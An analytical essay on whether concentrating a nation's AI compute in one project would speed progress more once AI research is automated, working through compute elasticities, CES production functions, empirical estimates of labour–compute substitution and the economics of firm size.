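# Does concentrating compute in one AI project pay off more once AI research is automated?

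## What does it mean to concentrate compute in one AI project?

Companies build advanced AI systems with large numbers of specialised chips. Researchers call the use of those chips compute, and measure it by the calculations the chips perform. A nation can pool its AI compute under one project that decides how to use all of it, or split the same total among several projects that decide separately. Today rival companies hold most of the chips used to build the strongest American models. Some proposals for governing AI would merge such efforts into one, and one question about those proposals is how merging would affect the speed of AI progress.

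Suppose one nation has five units of compute, split equally among five rival projects, and another has two units, all in a single project. The first nation has two and a half times as much compute, but each of its projects has half as much as the second nation's project. If the five rivals keep their findings secret, each has only its own unit to make progress with, and the second nation pulls ahead as long as more compute means faster progress. If every finding leaks within weeks, each of the five projects benefits from research done with all five units, and the first nation may well be ahead, though none of its projects can train a model on as many chips as the second nation's project can.

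Automating AI research could change how much concentrating compute pays off. Today, a project with twice the chips does not usually have twice the good researchers, because skilled people are scarce and take years to train. Under automated AI research, AI systems do most or all of the work of designing, running and interpreting AI experiments. These systems are software that runs on chips, so a project that doubles its compute can double its research staff along with its experiments. It is not obvious that pooling compute would then pay off more, because automation also gives every small project far more researchers than it had before.

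### Three uses for the same chips

A project uses its research compute in three ways. It trains the main model in a single large computation, called the frontier training run. It runs experiments, which are smaller training jobs and tests that show whether an idea works before the project tries it in the main model. It also runs copies of finished models as AI researchers that write code, launch experiments and read the results. (Running a model after its training is called inference.) *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI systems that help to build better AI systems, treats these three uses as separate inputs because a shortage of any one could hold back progress even when the others are plentiful.

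Until recently, experiments used most of the compute that AI companies spent on research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You, of the research group Epoch AI, that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, which here include any training that did not directly shape a public product. Other researchers found similar ratios at Chinese companies. Cunningham and colleagues could not find any figures for spending on running AI researchers.

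That use has since grown very fast. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of a new model, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote the figure but assume that the share of spending was probably still low. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, coding inference must have started below 1% of research compute, so the large increase partly reflects the low starting point. OpenAI also warned that such numbers track adoption and do not by themselves measure research progress.

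The level of this share would be more useful than its growth rate, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its own. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies disclose three things, including how they allocate compute. OpenAI and Anthropic may define AI-driven R&D differently. If OpenAI's share had also ended near 12%, it would have started the year at about an eighth of one percent.

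Agents also account for a growing share of working time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been below the humans'. At Anthropic, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, counted six hours of interactive agent work for every employee hour by August. But an hour of agent work isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and how much work agents finish without help is a more telling measure. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of R&D work its systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

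AI research is only partly automated, and unevenly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, watching over the training) and research. Most of what agents do is still engineering. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its coding agents wrote, and that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

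An episode at OpenAI that August gives some idea of what it means for one project to decide how all its compute is used. New security rules restricted work on a model called Astra. In the following week, within the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use by other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI was able to reassign most of the freed chips within days. If one company had owned the chips and a competitor had had the useful work, the two would have had to negotiate a lease.

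### What the comparison holds equal

The two nations above differ in both how much compute they have and how they arrange it, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the arrangement. To isolate it, we can compare two nations that each have five units of compute, where one puts all five in a single project and the other splits them across five projects. We measure each nation's speed by its most advanced project, because the question is how soon a given capability first exists anywhere in the country. The work of the four trailing projects therefore counts only to the extent that it reaches the leader. We call a finding that reaches the leader a spillover.

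An example with five equal rivals makes pooling look especially beneficial. The gain depends less on the number of projects than on the share of compute the leading one already holds. Merging all the projects would give a leader with a fifth of the total five times its present compute, but would only double the compute of a leader with half.

The equal-total assumption also leaves out the AI chips that AI projects do not hold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's research, training and customer service together used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half. These figures are for the world rather than one country, but they show that merging the leading labs is different from pooling all of a country's chips. A government that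 pooled all the chips would also be taking them from users outside those labs.

A nation's total compute isn't fixed either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. Outside investors have financed much of this growth across the industry. It's quite unclear whether they, or taxpayers, would fund a single project at the same rate, and over a few years a difference in growth of that size would outweigh any gain from pooling the chips.

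AI companies also use some of their compute to serve customers. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) estimates from the filing that this accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. A national project could use the chips that serve customers for research instead, but it would then lose revenue that helps buy more chips.

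### Two ways for the returns to rise

The quantity that ties compute to speed is the compute elasticity: the percentage by which research speeds up when a project's compute rises by one percent, at a given level of technology. In the notation that Cunningham and colleagues use, the elasticity of an output $Y$ with respect to an input $X$ is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log X}.$$

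If the elasticity is constant, a project's speed is proportional to $C^{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is its compute and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, a project with five times the compute moves $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2, times as fast. With an elasticity of 1, it moves five times as fast, and with an elasticity of zero, the extra compute doesn't make it faster. Researchers disagree about how large the elasticity is.

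The prediction that returns to pooling will rise with automation could mean two things. One is that the elasticity will rise, so that the same fivefold advantage in compute yields a larger ratio of speeds. The other is that the elasticity will stay the same while everyone's research gets faster, so that the same ratio of speeds produces a wider gap in capability by any given date. The table illustrates both with invented numbers. It measures progress in years of research at the current pace of a one-unit project, and assumes that the two projects start at the same level, learn nothing from each other and keep a steady speed.

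| | Speed with one unit | Speed with five units | Gap after one year | Time the smaller project needs to close that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, elasticity 0.5 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.2 years' worth | 1.2 years |
| Elasticity rises to 0.8 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 years' worth | 2.6 years |
| Elasticity stays at 0.5, all research ten times faster | 10 | 22 | 12 years' worth | 1.2 years |

The two meanings give different answers in the last column. When all research runs ten times faster, the gap in capability after a year grows tenfold, but the smaller project also covers ground ten times faster, so it still needs 1.2 years to get to where its rival stands. The delay in reaching a fixed milestone shrinks. For example, if a goal would take the larger project about 10 years at today's speeds and the smaller one 22, the delay is about 12 years. With all research ten times faster, they need about 1 year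 and 2.2 years, and the delay is only 1.2 years. A military planner comparing two arsenals on a certain day would look at the gap in capability, while someone who wants to know how much sooner a pooled project would reach a fixed goal would look at the delay. That delay gets shorter when all research speeds up, but longer when the elasticity rises.

There is a simple argument for expecting such a rise. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They show that in a project that spends its budget well, the elasticity of effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. If another dollar spent on chips produced more research than another dollar spent on wages, a manager would shift spending to chips until the returns were equal. As AI systems replace staff, the share of the budget spent on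 wages shrinks and the share spent on compute grows. At full automation, nearly the whole budget goes to compute, so doubling compute doubles research effort.

The compute elasticity is roughly the product of two elasticities, one from compute to research effort and the other from research effort to the rate of new discoveries. If a vast number of automated researchers mostly repeat one another's work, the second elasticity may fall while the first rises. We can't tell from the budget argument which change is larger.

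There is already some evidence of a general speeding-up, the condition in the table's last row. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result as Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and the figure drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an example of splitting, in which Anthropic redacted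 most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative on the ground that it could help other AI developers go faster.

### The two positions

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discussed this question early on in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that they describe as rough. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) They argue that "compute amalgamation", the joining of all Western AI chips in one project, would speed that project up, but that centralising would probably also add bureaucracy and might reduce innovation by eliminating rival projects. They add that China might respond by trying to slow the American effort, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or by centralising its own projects and speeding up too. They find the net effect on speed unclear, and tentatively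 oppose centralising because of the dangers of concentrated power instead.

The case that automation tips this balance towards pooling is that it would remove a limit on research that more chips do little to relieve. At Anthropic that limit is increasingly human attention, which Wilmers and colleagues found had become the bottleneck on what the company's agents produce. If research no longer needed people, it would be limited by things that more chips can provide. OpenAI similarly says that compute may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems do expert-level research at today's running costs, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. A pooled project would have several times that workforce, more compute for its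 experiments and a larger frontier training run at the end. Its better models would then be even better researchers, which would widen its lead over rivals.

One could also argue from those same millions of researchers that automation weakens the case for merging projects, because it removes one of the better reasons to merge, the scarcity of researchers. If one developer's chips already support that many, five times the compute would add researchers where they are least needed. Chan and colleagues themselves list diminishing returns among the frictions on automated research, since added researchers may duplicate one another's work or find that the most valuable work can't be split into parallel pieces. Some steps also take time however many researchers there are, and frontier training runs can last three months or more. On this view, five separate projects would each have ample research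 staff, wouldn't need to agree on a direction, and would compete with one another.

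## How much faster does a project go with more compute?

Both positions make assumptions about how researchers and chips combine. Economists express such assumptions as a production function, a formula that calculates output from quantities of inputs. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one for AI research as part of its AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI systems will take over coding and then the rest of AI research. One block of the model's equations relates coding labour and experiment compute to the pace of research, and these equations are enough to calculate a compute elasticity.

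### From coders and chips to research speed

The model raises coding labour, the combined work of all human and AI coders, to the power 0.5. Four times as many coders therefore help only as much as making the existing ones twice as fast, because coders working in parallel can't build on one another's unfinished work. Returns diminish less for experiment compute, which has an exponent of 0.65, so ten times the chips count as about 4.5 times.

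Labour and compute then have to combine. Coders with no chips to run their code on learn very little, and chips without new code sit idle. The model joins the two in what economists call a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

$$Q = \left[\alpha\,(E^{0.65})^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\,(L^{0.5})^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $L$ is coding labour, $E$ is experiment compute, and $\alpha$ is a constant that sets how much each counts. Experiment throughput, $Q$, is roughly the amount of useful experimentation the project does.

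The parameter $\rho$ describes how well labour and compute can substitute for each other. If it were 1, a project could do without either input as long as it had enough of the other. At 0, the formula becomes a simple product, in which a one percent rise in an input always has the same percentage effect. As $\rho$ becomes very negative, the project needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle factory needs frames and wheels. The model's median value is −0.155, which makes labour and compute slight complements. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is 0.87 here. Inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

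In the model, research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results). At a given level of technology, software improves at a rate proportional to research effort. So if taste is fixed, a one percent rise in throughput makes software improve one percent faster.

These values rest largely on judgement and on interviews and surveys about how research would go with ten times more or ten times less experiment compute, or with unlimited coding labour. The forecasters describe only some of the model's parameters as grounded in data and the rest as intuitive guesses. The answers leave wide uncertainty, and the 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace.

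### Pooling chips with and without the coders

A project can gain compute in two ways. It might get more chips and keep the same coders, as when a government hands one company its rivals' data centres but the rivals' staff go elsewhere. Or it might get more chips and more coders in the same proportion, as in a full merger. The forecasters did not publish an elasticity for either case, but both follow from their equations. Let $s$ be the weight of compute in the formula:

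$$s = \frac{\alpha E^{0.65\rho}}{\alpha E^{0.65\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{0.5\rho}}$$

Differentiating gives an elasticity of $0.65s$ when only the chips grow. When chips and coders grow together, it is $0.65s + 0.5(1-s)$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.65. Because $\rho$ is negative, the scarcer input carries more weight, so as labour becomes abundant, $s$ rises towards 1 and both elasticities approach 0.65.

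If labour and compute start with equal weights ($s = 0.5$), the elasticity is 0.325 for pooling chips alone and 0.575 for pooling chips and coders together. If effective labour (labour after the discount for working in parallel) then rises 100-fold, which takes 10,000 times as many coders, the weight on compute rises to 0.67 and the elasticity for pooling both rises to about 0.60. With only 100 times as many coders, the elasticity for pooling both rises to 0.588.

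| Number of coders, relative to the start | Elasticity, chips only | Elasticity, chips and coders | Speed-up from 4× the chips, same coders | Speed-up from 4× the chips and coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 1.5× | 2.2× |
| 100 | 0.382 | 0.588 | 1.7× | 2.3× |
| 10,000 | 0.436 | 0.601 | 1.8× | 2.3× |
| Unlimited | 0.65 | 0.65 | 2.5× | 2.5× |

Four times the compute makes a project about 2.5 times as fast at the highest elasticity, 0.65, and twice as fast at the lowest, 0.5. The figures for chips and coders together always fall within that range, and in practice they vary little.

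Automation also moves a project from one column of the table to the other. Extra chips may or may not come with extra human coders, but they always come with extra AI coders, because in the model a fixed percentage of a project's compute goes to running them. Whether automation raises the returns to pooling therefore depends on what pooling would bring today. If five equal projects merged now, chips and staff together, the equations imply that the merged project would go about 2.5 times as fast as each of the five. If they merged after a 100-fold rise in effective labour, it would go about 2.6 times as fast. But a company that received its four rivals' chips today without their coders would go only about 1.65 times as fast, so for that company automation would raise the gain from pooling from 1.65 to 2.6.

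Most real cases probably fall between these. Some of a merged rival's staff leave, and a company that buys more chips than its competitors, as some do now, can't expand its staff in proportion.

Equal weights are a convenient starting point, but they don't come from the model's own calibration. The forecasters estimate that ten times the experiment compute would multiply research effort by about 2.5, and that 100 times as many human coders would roughly double it. They also estimate that adding coding labour alone could never multiply it by more than about 15. A weight of 0.65 on compute roughly reproduces all three estimates. With that weight, the elasticity today is about 0.42 for chips alone and 0.60 for chips and coders together, so automation can add less than it would under equal weights.

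Company budgets provide a rough check on these elasticities. By the budget argument in the previous section, the elasticities imply spending of about 70% on compute and 30% on coders. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. That is close to the implied 30%, although the estimate covers more kinds of staff than coders.

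The wide disagreement about how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research matters much more for pooling chips alone than for pooling chips and coders together. Keeping $\rho$ at −0.155, the weight on compute today must be about 0.90 if unlimited labour would only double the pace of research, and about 0.44 if it would multiply the pace by 201. The elasticity then ranges from 0.29 to 0.58 for chips alone, but only from 0.57 to 0.63 for chips and coders together.

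### A simpler function

Ryan Greenblatt uses a plainer formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about a survey of staff productivity at Anthropic. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.) In it, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour speed})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute})^{0.45}.$$

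Labour speed is how fast each employee works, not how many there are. Greenblatt leans towards a simple product of this kind over a CES function. He is unsure of the exponents and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for compute. With the same staff, four times as many chips would make research 1.9 times as fast at his central value, and 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast across that range.

If compute and labour are multiplied together, the exponent on compute stays at 0.45 however plentiful labour becomes. Automation can then raise the returns to pooling compute only by letting chips supply labour. To estimate this effect, we can borrow the AI Futures Model's rule that effective labour grows with the square root of the number of coders. The exponent on the number of researchers would then be half of 0.55, and the elasticity for chips and labour together would be about 0.73, against 0.45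 for chips alone. That is higher than the AI Futures Model's figure, mainly because Greenblatt does not discount extra compute for running in parallel. He acknowledges that parallel compute is worse than faster compute but doubts that the difference is large in practice.

Faster algorithmic research also speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Pooling gives a project a bigger training run once, but it doesn't make the national supply of chips grow faster afterwards. So if pooling made algorithmic research 2.2 times as fast, steady progress in capabilities would be about 1.8 times as fast, in addition to the one-time gain from the larger run.

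Kwa (2026) applies the same formula to Anthropic, in a note that Kwa, a researcher at METR, says others there disagree with. Compute now triples every year, which raises research input by a factor of about 1.6. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents have made a researcher there about 2.5 times as productive. If we treat that as a 2.5-fold rise in effective labour and put it into the AI Futures Model with equal starting weights, the elasticity for chips alone rises from 0.325 to about 0.35. Most of the change the model predicts would therefore still be to come.

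### What AI companies bought

One can also infer the shape of the function from what companies have paid for. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know how easily research labour can replace research compute, because that determines whether adding many automated researchers could speed up research without more chips.

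Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from how companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade. $\sigma$ is the percentage by which companies raise compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls by one percent. The two inputs are substitutes if $\sigma$ is above one and complements if it is below one. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a commercial database, chip prices from rental rates, and wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where those existed and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

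In this first version, $\sigma$ came out at 2.58, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. A team with fewer chips could compensate by designing its experiments more carefully.

But a given amount of compute doesn't yield the same amount of knowledge every year. An experiment large enough to be informative about GPT-4 would have been enormous by GPT-2's standards. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They define this as research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs, times a factor for how well results from small experiments carry over to large models. Each calculation had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The second version gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. In their theory $\sigma$ can't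 be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A $\sigma$ of zero would mean that experiments and researchers work only in fixed proportions.

The same spending records support both results. Companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to compute. If compute is counted in calculations, they were buying more of it as it got cheaper. But experiments had become more expensive, so if compute is counted that way, companies were paying the higher price, presumably because they could not do without them.

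The evidence makes it hard to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. That counts against substitutes. However, they had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments per company constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

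The ratio also looks doubtful beside You's later estimate that experiments used far more compute than final training runs that year, although You may draw the line between research and training differently. The same proportional error every year would not affect the results, because the regression absorbs it, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would distort both regression estimates.

Whitfill and Wu's other checks mostly preserve the contrast between the two versions. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives 2.30 for raw compute and −0.01 for the second version. Starting in 2020 gives 1.49 and −0.77. But calculating the price of compute differently lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, even though it moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1, very close to the AI Futures Model's 0.87. The raw-compute estimate is therefore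 less settled than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

### What substitution means for pooling

For the question Whitfill and Wu asked, the difference between 2.58 and zero is decisive. For pooling it matters mostly before automation. Take a project whose spending is balanced between chips and people, and give it five times the chips but no more people. With a $\sigma$ of 2.58, its research effort rises about 2.7-fold. With a $\sigma$ of zero, its effort doesn't rise at all, because the existing staff are already running as many experiments as they can handle. Give it five times the people as well, and effort rises fivefold in both cases. (Whitfill and Wu then apply a further discount for work done in parallel, which they did not estimate.)

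After automation, extra chips always bring extra researchers, so the gain is the same under both estimates of $\sigma$. Returns to compute therefore rise most if labour and experiments are complements, because extra chips without extra staff then add almost nothing before automation. If the two are substitutes, extra chips already speed up research considerably before automation, so the increase is smaller.

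In the version with frontier experiments, the number of experiments a project can run depends on the size of its training run, because a larger training run requires larger experiments. Suppose that five projects merge and the new project trains a model with five times the compute. Each near-frontier experiment then takes five times as much compute, so the merged project can run no more of them than each of the five could before. With $\sigma$ near zero, its algorithms would improve no faster than theirs did, although its model would be better because it trained on more compute. If the merged project instead kept the training run at the old size and used the extra chips for experiments, it could run five times as many. It could also choose any mixture of the two, but the chips it puts into a larger model don't also speed up its research.

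The better small experiments predict large ones, the weaker this constraint is. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on this as mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and more research could improve the extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the ability to extrapolate doesn't affect the estimate of $\sigma$ if it stays constant. If AI researchers got steadily better at extrapolating, their labour would in effect supply more experiments, and a larger training run would slow a pooled project's research less.

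Once chips also supply the labour, the returns to pooling depend mainly on how much faster progress goes when every input grows together. The AI Futures Model has an exponent between 0.5 and 0.65 for this. Chan and colleagues average historical estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI research and get an exponent of 1.40 on research labour, so five times the labour would make progress 9.5 times as fast. They leave compute out of the formula for simplicity, but the stock of chips was growing quickly over the same years, so the exponent may include some of the effect of compute. Even so, an exponent below 1 is a judgement about parallel work that historical data don't obviously confirm.

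Later research has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour. It does not fully cover compute's roles or how a developer would divide its chips among them, and leaves both to future research.

### Using the formulas outside their range

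Greenblatt limits his formula to changes of less than about 30-fold in labour or compute, and says the relationship might be quite different over several orders of magnitude. Automation could easily exceed that limit. Going from today's research staffs to the millions that Chan and colleagues calculate would increase labour about a thousandfold.

The CES function has the same weakness. Suppose compute has a weight of 0.65 and $\rho$ is −0.05, −0.155 or −0.3. Ten times as many coders speed up research by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.5 in all three cases, a difference too small for any survey to detect. With unlimited coders, the speed-up is capped at about 5,500, 16 and 4 respectively. A forecast of total research speed that depends on which value of $\rho$ is right therefore deserves little trust.

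This problem affects the elasticity for pooled chips and labour much less, because that elasticity stays between 0.5 and 0.65 whatever $\rho$ is. Errors in the exponents would still affect it. The exponents describe human coders and experiments designed by human researchers, and the forecasters asked people about roughly tenfold changes in compute. AI researchers might learn to get the same information from smaller experiments, or move to kinds of research that need fewer chips. The AI Futures forecasters say their model leaves out the second possibility.

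*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives compute a much larger role than these formulas do. In a limiting case, it treats experiment compute as the only effective input to algorithmic progress. If that were true, extra researchers, human or AI, would add nothing, and automation would leave the returns to pooling compute about the same as they are now.

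Tom Davidson thinks that compute might not hold back a software-driven acceleration until its late stages. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, he argues against the sceptical view that machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments, and beyond some point having more AI systems write the code for them makes no difference. Economists often find that inputs are poor substitutes for each other in other industries, which seems to support the sceptics, but Davidson thinks labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research.

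Greenblatt and Lifland make the same point in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* by imagining an AI company with the same total compute as today's labs but fewer researchers and less time for them to work. Most people would expect such a company to make much less algorithmic progress. If having less labour slows progress that much, they argue, adding many fast automated researchers should speed it up a great deal.

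The argument has some force, but it doesn't rule out a bottleneck just above the present level of labour. If researchers and experiments were strong complements, and today's labs had roughly the right number of researchers for their chips, cutting staff would do great damage but adding staff would do little good. We would expect companies that try to spend their money well to be near that balance, since they would stop hiring at about the point where more researchers would have no experiments to run.

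Experiments inside the companies could replace much of this guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. With equal weights, the AI Futures Model's equations predict answers of about 1.2, 1.25 and 1.5 times. The last answer bears most directly on a merger. An answer of 2 instead of 1.5 would imply an elasticity of 1, so merging five equal projects would make research five times as fast instead of two and a half times.

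## What is lost when the same compute is split?

An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns, so splitting one project into several would seem to increase the total amount of research. At an elasticity of 0.65, the highest that the AI Futures Model allows when chips and coders grow together, four equal projects would each run at 41% of the original project's speed. Together, their speeds would add up to 162% of the original.

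That total matters little for the leader's speed, which is what we are measuring, unless the four projects discover different things and share them. Even if four small projects achieve more than one large one, the large one could achieve the same by dividing its chips among four teams.

### One project run as four

Economists have asked a version of this question about companies for a century. In *The limits of firms*, Williamson (2009) recalls Frank Knight's 1921 remark that writers often mentioned diminishing returns to management but seldom studied them. If large firms can do whatever small ones do, it isn't clear why the economy has more than one firm.

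Oliver Williamson set out the puzzle in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009). A firm that buys another could let it run exactly as before ("replication", in his terms) and step in only where coordination brings a net gain ("selective intervention"). A firm that managed both would never do worse than the separate companies and would sometimes do better. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, puts the argument in terms of projects: one firm could take on an almost unlimited number, each at least as profitable as it would be alone.

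Applied to AI, the argument implies that pooling compute is never worse than splitting it. A pooled project could give a quarter of its chips to each of four teams with separate leaders and plans. It would then have everything four rivals would have, and it could also share each result the same day, stop two teams from running the same experiment, and lend all the chips to one team for a frontier training run.

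Williamson replies that the arrangement depends on promises nobody can enforce. The new owner has to promise to let the acquired unit keep its earnings, to interfere only when doing so brings a gain, and to report and share the gains honestly. The unit's managers have to promise to look after equipment they no longer own. But the owner controls the accounts and can shift earnings, or misdescribe the circumstances to justify interfering. Careless use of equipment is discovered late and is hard to prove. Larger organisations also give people more scope for internal politics.

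The director of a pooled AI project might promise four teams a quarter of the chips each for two years, whatever happens. If one team has an exciting result after six months and another has nothing to show, the director can move the second team's chips within days, as OpenAI did with most of the chips it freed in August, and may well be right to. But the researchers know from the start that this could happen, so they have reason to choose work that will show results early and to spend time defending their allocation. A separate company with its own chips faces less of this risk, although its investors can also lose patience.

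Forethought similarly argues that a single project could more easily abandon internal markets or checks and balances, because it would keep them as a matter of policy and wouldn't need them to survive competition.

Some economists of the firm find Williamson's account muddled. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, notes that Williamson's main examples, neglected equipment and manipulated accounts, are costs of merging and not of intervening. The promises to reward innovation in full and to leave promotion prospects unchanged, which Williamson mentions only briefly, fit a research organisation better. Foss also questions whether promises are generally less reliable within firms than in markets, and suggests that where courts are weak they may be more reliable within a firm. Rival AI labs that agreed to share their secrets would have trouble proving in court that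 one of them had held something back, so a single project might have the advantage here.

*More on Selective Intervention* describes a case study of Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that experimented with a very flat, decentralised organisation. Interventions from above made the experiment difficult to sustain. Economists disagree, however, about whether broken promises are the main limit on the size of firms. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument about economic calculation, that managers need market prices to judge how best to use resources. A project that held nearly all of a nation's AI chips would have few outside prices for judging what an hour of chip time was worth.

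None of this establishes how large the loss is. Williamson's reply refutes the claim that a pooled project can always do at least as well as several rivals, but it doesn't show whether the pooled project would lose 2% of its speed or half.

### Where the diminishing returns come from

Whether splitting compute avoids diminishing returns depends on what causes them. Some causes are internal to an organisation. In a large project, approvals take longer, senior people can't follow everything, and a fashionable programme crowds out the others. Four smaller projects would suffer less from each of these problems. A large project can't always escape them by dividing itself, for the reasons Williamson gives.

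Other causes of loss affect the whole field, including duplication. If there were 400 promising ideas and four projects could each test 100, a pooled project could test all 400. Four secretive projects choosing at random would test about 273 different ideas between them, because they would often pick the same ones. If they all started with the same 100 favourites, they would test only 100. Real projects fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how diverse their approaches are.

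Waiting for results also limits progress, whether or not the compute is split. If an experiment takes a month and the next one depends on its result, neither extra chips in the same project nor extra projects can help much, because every project still has to wait the month.

The AI Futures Model's discount for coders who work in parallel belongs with these field-wide causes, because it still applies when the coders work at different companies. But respondents to the forecasters' surveys would probably also count some of the difficulties of running a larger organisation, so the 0.65 may reflect both kinds of cause.

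### Three degrees of sharing

A simple formula shows how much depends on spillovers. Let $s$ be the leader's share of the nation's compute, $\phi$ the fraction of its rivals' research effort that the leader can use, and $\varepsilon$ the compute elasticity. If the diminishing returns apply to the field as a whole, the leader's speed relative to that of a pooled project is

$$v = \left[s + \phi\,(1-s)\right]^{\varepsilon}.$$

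With four equal projects, $s$ is 0.25. The table shows results for three cases at an elasticity of 0.65, alongside the results if diminishing returns were entirely local. In the local version, diminishing returns apply to each project separately, and the leader then adds whatever output it can use from the other three. All of these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

| Share of rivals' effort the leader can use | Leader's speed relative to a pooled project, field-wide diminishing returns | Same, local diminishing returns |
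|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| Half | 74% | 102% |
| All, without duplication | 100% | 162% |

The 162% from the start of this section appears only in the bottom right corner. It requires full sharing, no duplication, diminishing returns that are purely local, and a pooled project that can't imitate its smaller rivals. If any of these conditions fails, the gain from splitting shrinks or becomes a loss.

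With field-wide diminishing returns, splitting never makes the leader faster than a smoothly run pooled project, but the leader could be faster than a badly run one. For that to happen, the pooled project would have to lose more than 26% of its speed to bureaucracy and broken promises if the leader can use half of its rivals' effort, or more than 59% if the leader can use none of it.

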